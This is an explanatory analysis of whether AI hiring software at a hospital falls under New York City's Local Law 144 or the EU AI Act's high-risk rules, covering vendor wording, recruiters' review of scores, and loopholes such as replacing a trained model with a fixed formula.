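The vendor's three descriptions make little difference in New York, because in each case the software produces a score that determines who advances. The software worked out part of its formula from past applications, which is enough to meet the city's definition of machine learning, even though "Sorts applications by the criteria you set" suggests that people wrote the formula. "Prepares your shortlist and drafts your letters" sounds harmless, but the wording that triggers the city's rules includes "assist". "Screens every applicant and handles the replies" is the most candid of the three.

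Whether the law applies depends on how the hospital uses that score. If nobody reads the applications below the minimum, the hospital relies solely on the software to reject those people, and it needs an annual audit. The recruiter's power to stop a letter would probably not change this, because a power the recruiter never uses is not another factor in the decision. If the recruiter reads every application and gives experience more weight than the score, the law probably does not apply. A recruiter who reads just the top twenty applications has considered other factors only for those twenty people.

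In Dublin, the software is on the EU's high-risk list under all three descriptions, because sorting, shortlisting and screening are all ways to filter job applications. The software profiles applicants by scoring them, which defeats the vendor's best argument, that an assistant which prepares a shortlist performs a preparatory task. This would be true even if the Dublin recruiter read every application in full. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that hiring software may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

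| Change | New York City | Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor renames the "agent" a "tool" or an "assistant" | Still covered | Still high-risk |
| A recruiter must approve each letter but looks only at the score | Still covered | Still high-risk |
| A recruiter reads every application and gives another factor more weight than the score | Probably not covered | Still high-risk |
| The hospital replaces the trained model with a fixed formula that people wrote | Not covered | Probably not an AI system under the act |
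| The software stops scoring and only copies licence numbers and dates into a table | Not covered | Probably exempt, but the vendor must document and register its claim |

The third change is the most open to abuse. It takes the New York hospital outside the law because of how its recruiters work, which outsiders cannot observe and the city seldom checks. It is also hard to believe of a large employer. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, said in a public comment on the rules that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one financial year, or about 1,000 a day. It said it needed data analytics to process them, and asked the city to consider exempting health care. It did not say how much weight its recruiters give to any score, but a hospital of that size would need a large staff to read every application carefully.

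A recruiter could avoid both the New York audit and the EU's high-risk duties by copying the trained model's most important rules into a fixed formula, such as ten points for recent hospital work and minus five for a gap in employment. The new software might reject nearly the same nurses, including a disproportionate number of women who had taken time off to raise children. A rejected nurse could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, as Derek Mobley sued Workday, but would have no published audit to start from.

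An inspector who doubted the New York hospital's account would need to know when recruiters opened each application and how often they departed from the software's ranking. If a recruiter marked 300 applications as "reviewed" in ten minutes and accepted every rejection, the hospital would still be relying on the score alone, whatever its policy said. Local Law 144 requires the hospital to publish its audit results, but the department's rule does not require it to publish a log of recruiters' reviews.
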